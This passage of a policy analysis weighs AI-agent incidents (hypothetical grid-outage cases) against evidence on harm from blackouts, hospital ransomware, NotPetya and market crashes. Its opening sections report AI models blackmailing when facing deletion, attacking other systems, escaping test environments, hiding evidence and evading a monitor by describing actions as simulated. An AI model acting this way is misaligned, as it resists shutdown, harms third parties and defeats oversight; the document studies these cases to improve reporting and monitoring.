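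*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which closer study found an innocent explanation for alarming behaviour. In a test where Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion, for example, the model blackmailed someone in 86% of runs. This fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to think about whether it could continue pursuing its goals. The post calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. Mythos 5 is hard to classify because its biased reasoning may have kept it from realising that it was causing harm.

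How people should respond depends on whether the model is confused or deliberately evading control. Blocking destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough for a confused model, but one that is evading control will look for a way around the block.

Reruns also help to show how widely a warning applies. In a simulated exercise similar to the one that went wrong, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The models always treated some part of the situation as fake, correctly, and an automated tester was trying to provoke them, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. In a simplified copy of OpenAI's case, none of Anthropic's current models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked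 it in 38% of runs. These results suggest that training matters a good deal and that a warning about one model may not apply to its successor.

The small event and the large one must also share a cause. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker found in 2007 that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. But slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, an AI agent that misspells customers' addresses gives little reason to expect a blackout, but one that explains away evidence of harm to real people might do the same while helping to run a power grid.

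Some warnings matter whatever the model's motives were. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic would have had to fix this weakness even if Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake.

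### Too many reports, and two kinds of report

The European Commission's worry about reports that call for no action applies even more strongly to near misses. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly cautions that investigations take so much work that too many false alarms would make them infeasible. There are already many candidates for investigation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report, including fabricated results, escapes from test environments and attempts to hide evidence.

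A regulator could deal with this by requiring two kinds of report. Events that did serious harm would need a full report within the existing deadlines. For a near miss, the developer would fill in a short form stating what the system did, what access it had, what stopped it and what it might have done if it had not been stopped. Events with the same cause could share a form, so Irregular's open connection would lead to one form instead of eight. Officials would ask for more information only if a form described something alarming or if several developers reported the same problem.

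This seems workable, since aviation already does something similar. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its analysts screen them all but study only some in detail. METR has proposed a similar division of labour for AI, in which companies would log incidents systematically and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst. Investigators would ask, among other things, whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, which limits how many can be done. Arnold and Llerena want this work done by a federal body modelled on the US agency that investigates plane crashes, according to Common Dreams.

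The comparison with aviation is imperfect, because a pilot who reports a mistake is protected from a penalty, while an AI company that reports one may mostly get bad publicity. Google did not think the three break-ins by its Gemini model required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Letting companies report confidentially might help, but if reporting were purely voluntary, they would probably leave out the cases they find most embarrassing.

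Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. The earliest of Anthropic's four cases happened in January, four months before Google's, but Anthropic found it only in August. If Anthropic had noticed it sooner and told Irregular, the later break-ins might never have happened. A reporting duty would have achieved nothing here without better monitoring.

### The order of the three cases reverses

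The severity entries do not change, and OUTAGE still ranks first at the assumed prices. The warning entries are harder to fill in because they depend on why the agent made its error. Because the three cases share a cause, they give much the same warning about the agent itself, but they differ in what they show about the distributor's safeguards.

RECORDS is probably the strongest warning, because nobody noticed the errors for three weeks. The next undetected error might be in the records that repair crews use to check which lines are live.

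TRANSFORMER comes second. The transformer's protective equipment failed, and only spare capacity elsewhere kept the outage short. If engineers had been unable to reroute the supply, 5,000 customers could have been without power for two years. That would be 87.6 million customer-hours, or $876 million, more than 19 times the cost of OUTAGE. The distributor would surely have brought in generators long before then, but the figure shows how much depended on the spare capacity.

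OUTAGE comes last, because everyone noticed it at once and engineers restored the power within hours. It would move to the top if an investigation found that the agent had seen the alarms and carried on. In the version where a technician cancels the command, the severity entry is zero, but the distributor should still require someone's approval before the agent can cut off half a million customers.

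## Whether people are still harmed after service returns

The $45 million loss in OUTAGE includes no deaths or injuries. If the power cut harmed nobody's health, calling it a temporary harm would be fair. But a death during those nine hours would be permanent, and even a few would change how most assessors judge the case.

The best evidence comes from outages unrelated to AI. Researchers have looked for deaths and injuries after large blackouts and after ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment.

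Officials usually count deaths case by case, which misses any death that nobody connects with the outage. Statisticians instead compare the number of people who died with the number expected without the outage, and call the difference excess deaths. This method includes the deaths that officials miss, but it also includes the effects of anything else unusual that happened at the same time.

### Ransomware attacks on US hospitals

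In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied whether patients who were in a US hospital when an attack began were more likely to die there. They linked a database of attacks on hospitals to the records of Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

People who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those whose stay has just ended, so comparing only these two groups would be misleading. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state that were not under attack, and measured how much wider the gap between the two groups was at the attacked hospitals.

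About 3.7% of the patients in the sample died in hospital. Neprash and colleagues estimate that being in hospital when an attack began raised a patient's risk of dying there by 1.27 percentage points, or 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. The increase was 1.40 points, or 38%, when the comparison was limited to hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. These estimates amount to about one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients in hospital when an attack began.

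Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week, but patient numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). An assessor who checked only patient numbers a month after the attack would have found nothing wrong.

In an earlier draft covering 74 attacks on 163 hospitals, however, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients who died during an attack might have died within weeks anyway, or the longer period may have made the effect harder to detect. But they also found that deaths in hospital rose more in the 31 attacks that had visibly delayed care or diverted ambulances, as one would expect if the disruption was killing people.

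### Neighbouring hospitals

When a hospital turns ambulances away, another hospital has to take the patients. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego for about a month. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared care at two nearby emergency departments before and during the attack. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the median wait for a treatment room went from 21 to 31 minutes. The number of patients who left without seeing a clinician more than doubled, from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but staff scanned those patients as quickly as before.

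It is less clear whether anyone died because of the crowding. Neprash and colleagues found no detectable rise in mortality among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, includes a finding by Pham and colleagues (2024) about people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. During an attack, the share who survived with good brain function at neighbouring hospitals fell from 40% to 4.5%. A rate of 4.5% could mean one such survivor among 22 patients, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. The two findings are compatible, because they concern different patients and because someone who survives with brain damage is not counted as a death.

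San Diego had other large hospitals nearby. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* warns that a disruption of the same size may do more harm in rural areas, where patients have to travel further.

### Patient harm after the Synnovis attack

The June 2024 cyber-attack on Synnovis, the London blood-testing company, led the two worst-affected hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. The trusts could also no longer match donated blood to individual patients, so they had to rely on type O.

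The count of harmed patients kept growing after most services had returned. Digital Health News' *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of 'moderate' patient harm* (2024) reported that the local health board had linked 498 safety incidents to the attack by November 2024. The board rated 114 as low harm and five as moderate, and was still reviewing 91 events. By the following year it had counted 170 harmed patients, most with low harm, according to Cyber Daily.

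King's College Hospital's trust said the delayed blood test was one of several factors in the death mentioned earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*. The trust did not say that the patient would have lived without the attack, and it may be impossible to know whether they would have.

These figures have no comparison group. Hospitals record safety incidents in ordinary months too, and staff working on paper during a crisis probably report fewer than usual. The Synnovis case shows how an outage can harm patients, but the Medicare study gives a better idea of how often this happens.

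### Blackouts in New York and Spain

New York City lost power at about 4:10 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a day with temperatures above 90°F (32°C). Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early morning on 15 August and to the whole city by that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, used daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would have died on the days of the blackout if the power had stayed on, allowing for the weather, the season and the day of the week. They found about 90 excess deaths. Accidental deaths more than doubled, while deaths from other causes rose by 25%, with a confidence interval of 12% to 41%. Mortality then stayed slightly high for the rest of August, when it should have dipped if the blackout had only killed people who were days from death.

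Anderson and Bell adjusted for the weather, so the estimate should leave out people who would have died of the heat even with the power on. It can still include, correctly, people who died because the blackout stopped their air conditioning.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which lasted about ten hours, is a cleaner test because the weather was mild. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate that 167 more people than expected died in Spain over three days, a rise of 2.4%. Officials had confirmed only seven deaths from the blackout there. Nearly all the excess deaths came in the two days after power returned, though delays in recording deaths might explain part of this timing. They found no clear excess in Portugal.

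The Spanish estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300 deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess over the full week, and they suggest that very frail people may have died slightly earlier than they otherwise would have. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's official monitoring system and got a similar figure of 147, but with an interval from −35 to 330. It also reports that comparable excesses had occurred in earlier years without a blackout. The blackout probably killed more than seven people in Spain, but how many more is very uncertain.

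### Separating the cold from the power cuts in Texas

In February 2021 a winter storm brought record cold to Texas, and the electricity system failed. More than two-thirds of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours. The state's final count was 246 deaths. Of these, 161 people died from exposure to the cold, 25 from illnesses that got worse, 22 on icy roads, 19 from carbon monoxide and 10 in fires, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Most of the rest died of injuries from falls and similar accidents.

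The true number of deaths is probably much higher than the official count. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in the worst week, with a range of 426 to 978. Karlinsky, a specialist in excess mortality, estimated 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). State officials replied that they had counted confirmed deaths and that his figure was a statistical exercise. That is true, but a count of confirmed deaths can miss some that the blackout contributed to, because a coroner who records a heart attack may not know that the person had spent the night in an unheated house.

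We can't tell from the official categories how many people the power cuts killed. The power cuts presumably caused most of the carbon monoxide deaths but only a minority of the road deaths. Someone who froze at home without heating died of both the cold and the power cut, so we should ask whether she would have survived if the power had stayed on.

Neighbouring states also had severe cold, but most people there kept their electricity, and neither BuzzFeed News nor Karlinsky found a similar spike in deaths. Karlinsky concludes that the power cuts probably caused most of the excess deaths in Texas. This seems likely, although states also differ in how well their houses hold heat, and many Texans lost their water supply too.

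*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison, among 1,174 nursing homes that all went through the same storm. Weekly deaths were falling everywhere at the time, mainly because of COVID-19 vaccines, but in weeks two to five after the storm they had fallen less in the homes that had lost power or water. The difference was 0.13 percentage points a week (interval 0.03 to 0.23), when roughly 0.5% of residents were dying each week. For the roughly 8,000 residents of those homes, that comes to about 40 extra deaths over the four weeks.

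The difference was much larger, at 0.60 points, in homes that lost both power and water. It was not statistically significant in homes that lost only power. Nursing homes may cope fairly well without power as long as they have running water, but the homes reported their own outages and did not record how long they lasted.

Data from Florida nursing homes give stronger evidence about the effect of losing power alone. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha et al., 2021) found that after Hurricane Irma, residents of homes that lost power had 24% higher odds of dying within a week, and 12% higher odds of dying within 30 days, than residents of other homes.

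### What researchers measured during the CrowdStrike outage

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 also affected many hospitals, but there is no comparable estimate of deaths. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospital systems over the internet to detect ransomware. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that, on the day of the update, they found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. Of 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 were directly relevant to patients, such as those for medical images, health records and fetal monitoring. About 58% of the disruptions they timed ended within six hours, while 8% lasted more than two days.

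Tully and colleagues could see from outside that a system had stopped responding, but not what happened on the wards. Some staff may have had another way into the same records, while others may have lost access when they urgently needed them. The study contains no data on deaths, delayed operations or medical errors, so it can't show whether the outage harmed patients. Researchers could use the Medicare study's method to compare deaths at the disrupted hospitals with deaths elsewhere, though an effect that lasted six hours would be hard to detect.

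In the best-known cost estimate, the insurance firm Parametrix put direct losses at $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft. The worldwide total must be higher, because this figure leaves out smaller firms, public hospitals and most companies outside the United States. It also does not include the cost of harm to patients.

### How a short outage does permanent harm

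After a stroke, a cardiac arrest or a serious injury, a delay of minutes or hours can decide whether someone lives. According to Straw and colleagues, cyberattacks also put at risk patients whose treatment depends on computers and whose condition can worsen quickly, such as those with cancer or diabetes. Dialysis patients face a similar risk during a power cut. Julius Gonzales, an 80-year-old Texan, drove to his dialysis appointment during the 2021 storm and found the clinic closed because it had no power. According to BuzzFeed News, he died at home early the next morning, and his death certificate listed heart disease.

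Power cuts also stop medical equipment at home. In New York, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department. Prezant, Clair and colleagues report in *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout* that failed breathing devices led to more emergency calls and hospital visits during the blackout. In Texas, 89-year-old Eula Piangenti went without her oxygen supply for about 18 hours and died shortly after the power came back. The medical examiner first recorded the cause of death as heart failure, and changed it to exposure during the storm only after a journalist asked about the case.

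Other people die from what they do to cope without power, such as running generators indoors, burning charcoal for warmth or lighting the house with candles. Carbon monoxide and fires caused four of the eight deaths that officials in Spain and Portugal linked to the 2025 blackout, even though hardly anyone there needed heating.

People also need help more often when it is harder to get. In Houston, ambulance crews sometimes could not answer every call, partly because hospitals on emergency power were slow to admit the patients they brought in. Other Texan cities had sent crews after earlier disasters, but this time they were short of ambulances too. A frail person in a tall building may be unable to leave without a working lift. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists failed lifts, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies among the likely reasons for the deaths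 in New York.

### How harm grows with duration

An assessor could safely ignore outages below some number of hours if short outages were harmless and long ones deadly. Two pieces of evidence suggest this pattern. The WannaCry ransomware attack on British hospitals in 2017 ended within a day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day that week, but Dameff and colleagues note that the same analysis found no difference in mortality. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* did find higher mortality at the affected hospitals in 2017, but a figure for the whole year is weak evidence about one week. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (Yamasaki and colleagues, 2024) found that heat was no deadlier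 in areas with worse outages after a typhoon cut power around Tokyo in 2019.

The evidence from blackouts points the other way. Deaths rose by 2% to 6% in the days after smaller power cuts in New York between 2002 and 2014, according to a study that Konstantinoudis and Riou cite. A rough comparison of the three large blackouts also shows no sudden jump:

| | Spain, 2025 | New York, 2003 | Texas, 2021 |
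| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time without power | about 10 hours | about 12 to 28 hours | 42 hours on average |
| People without power | about 45 million | about 8 million | about 19 million |
| Weather | mild | hot | freezing |
| Excess deaths | 167 | about 90 | 702 |
| Excess deaths per million person-hours | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each hour without power was about twice as deadly in Texas as in Spain. But the cold could easily explain the difference, and the two estimates are uncertain enough that the true rates might be equal. The three events cannot show how deaths per hour change with the length of an outage, because length and weather changed together.

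Better data would need to record when each household or hospital got its power back. García-García and colleagues point out that power in Spain came back at different times even within the same town, and that there are no official records of those times.

The danger to one person rises sharply at certain points, such as when the battery of an oxygen machine runs out or when a patient misses a second dialysis session. These points come at different times for different people, from minutes to several days after the power fails, so the danger across a whole city would probably rise fairly steadily. The time limits in outage reporting rules help keep down the number of reports, but nothing in this evidence suggests that people are safe until the limit passes.

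### Using this evidence for AI-caused outages

An oxygen machine stops in the same way whether a storm, a thief or an AI agent cut the power. The health effects of an ordinary blackout should therefore be a good guide to those of OUTAGE, provided the place, season and length are the same.

If 400,000 of the customers in OUTAGE are households with 2.5 people each, a million people lose power for nine hours. At the Spanish rate, about three of them would die, with an uncertainty range from less than one to six. Valued at $13.2 million each, three deaths would add about $40 million and nearly double the cost of OUTAGE. If the victims were already close to death, an assessor who counts lost years of life would add much less. TRANSFORMER affects a hundredth as many people, so the expected number of deaths is about 0.03.

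These figures may be too high for a typical outage, because researchers tend to study blackouts that made the news. They may be too low for a failure that affects many regions at once. If distributors across a country used the same agent and it made the same error everywhere, no region would have ambulances to spare for its neighbours, as happened in Texas.

The ransomware studies are a poorer guide to RECORDS. Doctors and nurses notice a ransomware attack, so they know to switch to paper. If an agent silently changed patients' drug doses, every screen would still appear to be working, so staff would have no such warning and the harm could be greater. The danger is smaller in an electricity company, unless the corrupted records include the list of customers who depend on medical equipment.

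None of this evidence shows how often AI agents will cause outages or how long engineers will take to repair them. Companies also cannot use it to identify which deaths to report. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly, but excess deaths are a difference between two totals, which doesn't show who died because of the outage. A provider has ten days to report a death, whereas the first study of the Spanish blackout appeared about two months afterwards and the second after nearly fifteen months. If the agent in OUTAGE caused the deaths of three frail people in their homes, the distributor would probably never find out who they were.

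## Whether financial and market losses are recovered

Apart from any deaths, most of what people lose in OUTAGE is money and time. Lord Denning thought that people who lose a day's work to a power cut try to make it up the next day, and assessors sometimes assume the same about whole economies. If the assessors are right, a loss that looks large on the day may be small by the end of the year.

Whether losses are recovered depends on what happened to the lost sales. Suppose an AI agent stops a paint factory for a week, and the factory misses $10 million of sales. Some customers buy the paint later, others buy it from a rival, and the rest go without. The figures below are assumptions.

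| What customers do | Sales the factory misses | What everyone together loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait and buy later | $4 million | $0.3 million of overtime to catch up |
| Buy from a rival | $3 million | $0.2 million of extra transport |
| Go without | $3 million | $1.5 million, because the factory saves $1.5 million of materials |
| Total | $10 million | $2 million |

The true total is somewhat above $2 million, since some of the people who went without would have paid more than the asking price, but it is far below $10 million. The factory's owners also lose the profit on the sales that went to the rival, so the total alone is not enough to identify who was hurt.

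In financial markets, a loss can also be a transfer of wealth. If one trader sells shares for $1,000 less than they are worth, whoever buys them gains $1,000.

### What NotPetya cost

Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware on 27 June 2017 through tax software that firms in Ukraine had to use. It spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries and stopped much of their work for weeks. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) searched for academic estimates of the damage and found only one whose method was explained.

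That estimate comes from *Pirates without Borders* (2020), by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, three economists at the US Federal Reserve. They first added up what eight large listed companies said the attack had cost them. The total was $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

Some of the losses were only delayed sales. The skincare company Beiersdorf said that €35 million of its sales had moved from the second quarter to the third, which is apparently most of the $43 million loss that the economists count for it. Other losses were permanent, because later sales can't recover money spent on responding to the attack. The food company Mondelez's $180 million loss included $84 million for investigating the attack and restoring its networks, and the software company Nuance's $92 million loss included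 $24 million for restoration.

The economists then compared the eight companies' customers with similar firms that bought from none of the eight, before and after the attack. The customers' yearly profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the other firms, and the economists put the combined loss at $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss. They found no clear effect on the eight companies' suppliers.

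The GovAI report describes the $7.3 billion as lost revenue in its main text and as lost profits in its appendix. The original study measured profits. A firm that misses a sale usually also avoids some costs, as the paint factory did, so $7.3 billion of lost profit is a bigger loss than $7.3 billion of lost revenue. The $1.8 billion includes lost revenue, so the combined $9.1 billion mixes two different measures.

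The $7.3 billion estimate is also less reliable than it seems, because it depends heavily on how the average loss is scaled up. If every customer had lost 1.3% of its assets, the total would be roughly $118 billion a year, based on the number of firms and average assets in the economists' table. That is hard to believe when the companies directly hit lost $1.8 billion. The $7.3 billion can be reproduced by instead cutting the customers' profits by 1.3%, a far smaller reduction. The economists call their figure conservative, and a total below $118 billion is probably right, because the largest customers own most of the assets and presumably have more alternative suppliers.

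#### Why the total may be too high

Halstead and Righetti say $9.1 billion may overstate the loss to society because customers may have bought later or from someone else.

Delayed sales are mainly a problem for estimates of the direct losses. The economists measured the customers' profits over whole years, so a sale that moved from July to September 2017 would not have lowered those profits.

Diverted sales could affect both figures. If a Maersk customer could not ship its goods and lost an order to a competitor, the study would record the customer's loss without subtracting the competitor's gain. If the competitor was in the comparison group, its gain would also slightly widen the measured gap.

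There is some evidence that having alternative suppliers limited the damage. Customers with five or more suppliers in the affected company's industry had no measurable fall in profits, while those with one to four lost 2.9% of their assets. So the claim that economies work around a disruption seems to hold where customers have alternatives. Electricity customers usually have none, because only one company runs the local power lines.

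#### Why the total may be too low

The study leaves out government agencies and hospitals everywhere, as well as all companies in Ukraine, which had about 75% of the infections. A Ukrainian official said that about 10% of the country's computers failed that day and that about half of those were beyond repair.

Adding Ukraine raises the dollar total by less than in proportion to its share of infections, because incomes there were much lower. After adjusting for this, Halstead and Righetti get roughly $17 billion in today's money, compared with $12.4 billion for the original estimate. They note that measuring harm in dollars may understate the harm to Ukrainians, as it does for other poor victims.

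They also estimated the worldwide damage using the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, and got only $2.6 billion. They trust this method less, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police described such figures at the time as "rather arbitrary calculations". Overall, they judge that damage of around $10 billion is plausible, which matches the figure US officials had given.

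#### What lasted after the systems came back

The customers used up cash reserves and borrowed from banks at higher interest rates than before, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a summary by the same economists. The customers did not cut jobs or investment. The economists add that the outcome could have been much worse if the attack had also hit the banks.

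The companies whose operations NotPetya stopped never regained some of their business. Within six months, their customers had added 13% to 15% more new suppliers than similar firms, and in 2018 those customers were more likely to drop the disrupted supplier. A lost customer is a lasting loss for Maersk or FedEx, but the economy loses little because another company now does the work.

Diverted and delayed sales would have to make up a very large part of the $45 million in OUTAGE to change its rank. If the same share of outage losses were recovered in both cases, OUTAGE would remain costlier than TRANSFORMER until that share reached about 82%. Shops and factories might recover that much, but households probably wouldn't, because they can't postpone their need for heat or sell spoiled food later.

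### The flash crash of May 2010

Share prices can recover much faster than sales. On 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell by more than 5% in five minutes, starting at about 2:40 p.m. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that the indexes regained almost all of that loss in the next 90 seconds. Her colleague Berman (2010) later said in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the main index products took ten minutes to recover. At the U.S. Senate hearing *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), a senator put the temporary loss at $1 trillion.

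Automated trading was involved, though no AI agent of today's kind was. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, which *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) values at over $4 billion. The program had no limit on price or time. Buyers had been offering to take about 100,000 contracts that morning, but only 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 within minutes after that. Prices then dropped sharply, and many firms that normally buy and sell shares all day stopped trading because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real.

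A safeguard in the futures market paused trading for five seconds at 2:45 p.m., and the futures price then rose. But many individual shares were still falling. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, fell as much as 36%, and some other companies' shares traded for a penny.

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but only those at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. level. How much people recovered therefore depended on whether they had traded in those few minutes and at what price.

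| What an investor did | What happened to the loss |
| --- | --- |
| Kept her shares | It disappeared when prices recovered |
| Sold at 65% below the earlier price | The exchange cancelled the sale and she got her shares back |
| Sold at 36% below the earlier price | The sale stood, and the buyer kept the gain |

More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3 p.m. sold within 10% of their earlier price, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* points out that substantial losses were still possible. Traders sold almost 500,000 Procter & Gamble shares in the minute when the price was lowest. Berman estimated that about $25 million would have bought that many shares at a 23% discount, so the sellers probably gave up more than $7 million on this one company.

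Many of the sales that afternoon were automatic. A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell if a share falls below a set price, and small investors use such orders to protect themselves. Schapiro said that the crash set off an estimated $2 billion of them. If those investors sold at 10% below the day's closing price, they lost $200 million. She offered the $200 million figure as an illustration, and nobody seems to have published an exact one.

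On these numbers, the permanent loss to small investors was about one five-thousandth of the temporary fall in share values. The loss was also a transfer, since the people who bought their shares gained the same $200 million.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In late July 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital made an error while installing new software. When the market opened on 1 August, the firm's system had 212 customer orders to fill, but it could not track when it had filled them, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it sent over four million orders and traded 397 million shares, according to SEC (2013). Knight ended up with several billion dollars of shares it did not want and eventually lost more than $460 million. The system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

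Knight could not cancel most of its losses or wait for them to reverse. It had to sell the unwanted shares quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. Investors rescued it within days in exchange for most of the company, and a rival took it over in 2013.

Most of the $460 million presumably went to the traders on the other side of Knight's orders, so an assessor who counts only losses to society as a whole would record much less. She would still count the cost of rescuing and merging a large firm, and the disruption to clients who relied on it. Both are much harder to measure than the trading loss, which may be why people usually quote only the $460 million.

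### AI agents that trade alike

Central banks worry that AI agents could cause a similar crash by reacting in the same way at the same time. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that agents which respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. If many firms use agents built on the same model, each agent might sensibly decide to sell, and together they could leave the market with no buyers even if none of them malfunctioned.

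The Bank of England highlighted the risk of correlated behaviour in April 2025 (GlobalCapital, *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*). A year later it told MPs that it was running simulations of herding, in which traders copy or unintentionally match one another (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). Its Financial Policy Committee expects the risks from AI to grow, "potentially rapidly" (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

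The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined AI's risks to finance in 2025. In June 2026 it proposed 12 practices for firms that use AI, which it has since finalised. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the FSB's concern that shared models, data and suppliers could lead firms to sell at the same time in a downturn. Many firms already use AI agents, though often for jobs such as fraud detection and customer service. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of respondents in finance used agents.

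These are mostly warnings about what might happen. OECD's *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor, reports that no harm had occurred as of April 2026. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) likewise treats a crash caused by trading agents as a plausible future harm. Two entries about British regulators are weak evidence about markets worldwide. It may also be hard to tell whether an AI agent caused a particular fall, since investigators took almost five months to explain the 2010 crash.

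Prices might not recover as quickly from a crash caused by AI agents as they did in 2010. They recovered then because buyers had only stopped buying temporarily, and nothing had happened to make Procter & Gamble worth a third less. A fall lasts longer if prices were too high beforehand, or if investors had borrowed to buy shares and their lenders force them to sell. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, warned the G20 of roughly this combination in an August 2026 letter, which described growing use of borrowed money alongside high valuations and optimism about AI (summarised in Financial Stability Board, 2026). An agent's error might start such a fall, but an assessor could not attribute all of it to the agent.

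The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of a working group discussed whether AI agents may act too fast for people to use a kill switch. The 2010 crash suggests that automatic pauses run by the exchange may help more, because they do not depend on anyone noticing the problem. After the crash, US exchanges began pausing trading in many individual shares for five minutes if a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes.

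### Whether a harm threshold should leave out share prices

SB 53 excludes lost equity value from its billion-dollar threshold. One good reason to do so is that paper losses can disappear. If such a threshold counted lost share value, the crash of 6 May 2010 would have exceeded it a thousandfold, although most investors who didn't trade during it lost nothing.

Counting falls in share prices can also count the same loss twice. The shares of the eight companies that NotPetya hit fell by about 5% around the time they disclosed the damage. Investors were presumably reacting to the repair bills and lost sales that the economists had already counted, so adding the fall in share value to the $1.8 billion would count those costs again.

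Share prices can also fall without causing the kind of harm that these assessments are meant to measure. In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable, low-cost AI model. Investors had lowered their expectations of Nvidia's future profits. A harm assessment should not count a loss caused by better competition as a catastrophe.

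The argument that transfers are not social losses is weaker. Theft is also a transfer, and SB 53 covers some thefts by AI models. People object to theft because it harms the victim, even though the thief gains. An investor whose stop-loss order sold her shares for a third less than their market value had agreed to the risks of trading, so her complaint is less serious than a theft victim's. But she still lost money, and she may be less able to afford the loss than the buyer would be. Suppose the $200 million in Schapiro's illustration moved from households on the median income to people on twice that. Under the UK Treasury's weights, the buyers' gain would count as about $80 million, leaving a net loss of $120 million.

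Business failures are a better reason to look beyond share prices. When a company closes, its staff lose their jobs and its customers have to find another supplier, and a market recovery does not reverse these losses. Knight, for example, almost failed because of trading losses it made in under an hour.

The evidence on lost trust is mixed. Schapiro said that investors had taken money out of US share funds in every week between the crash and her speech four months later, though she accepted there might be other reasons. If people stay away from the market, companies find it harder to raise money, which would be a lasting harm. However, a witness defending high-speed trading argued in Senate testimony, reproduced by InsuranceNewsNet, that small investors had simply moved to exchange-traded products, which took in almost $500 billion over the next few years. Despite the witness's position,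 the point about the funds is fair. It is hard to show that the crash kept many people out of the market for long.

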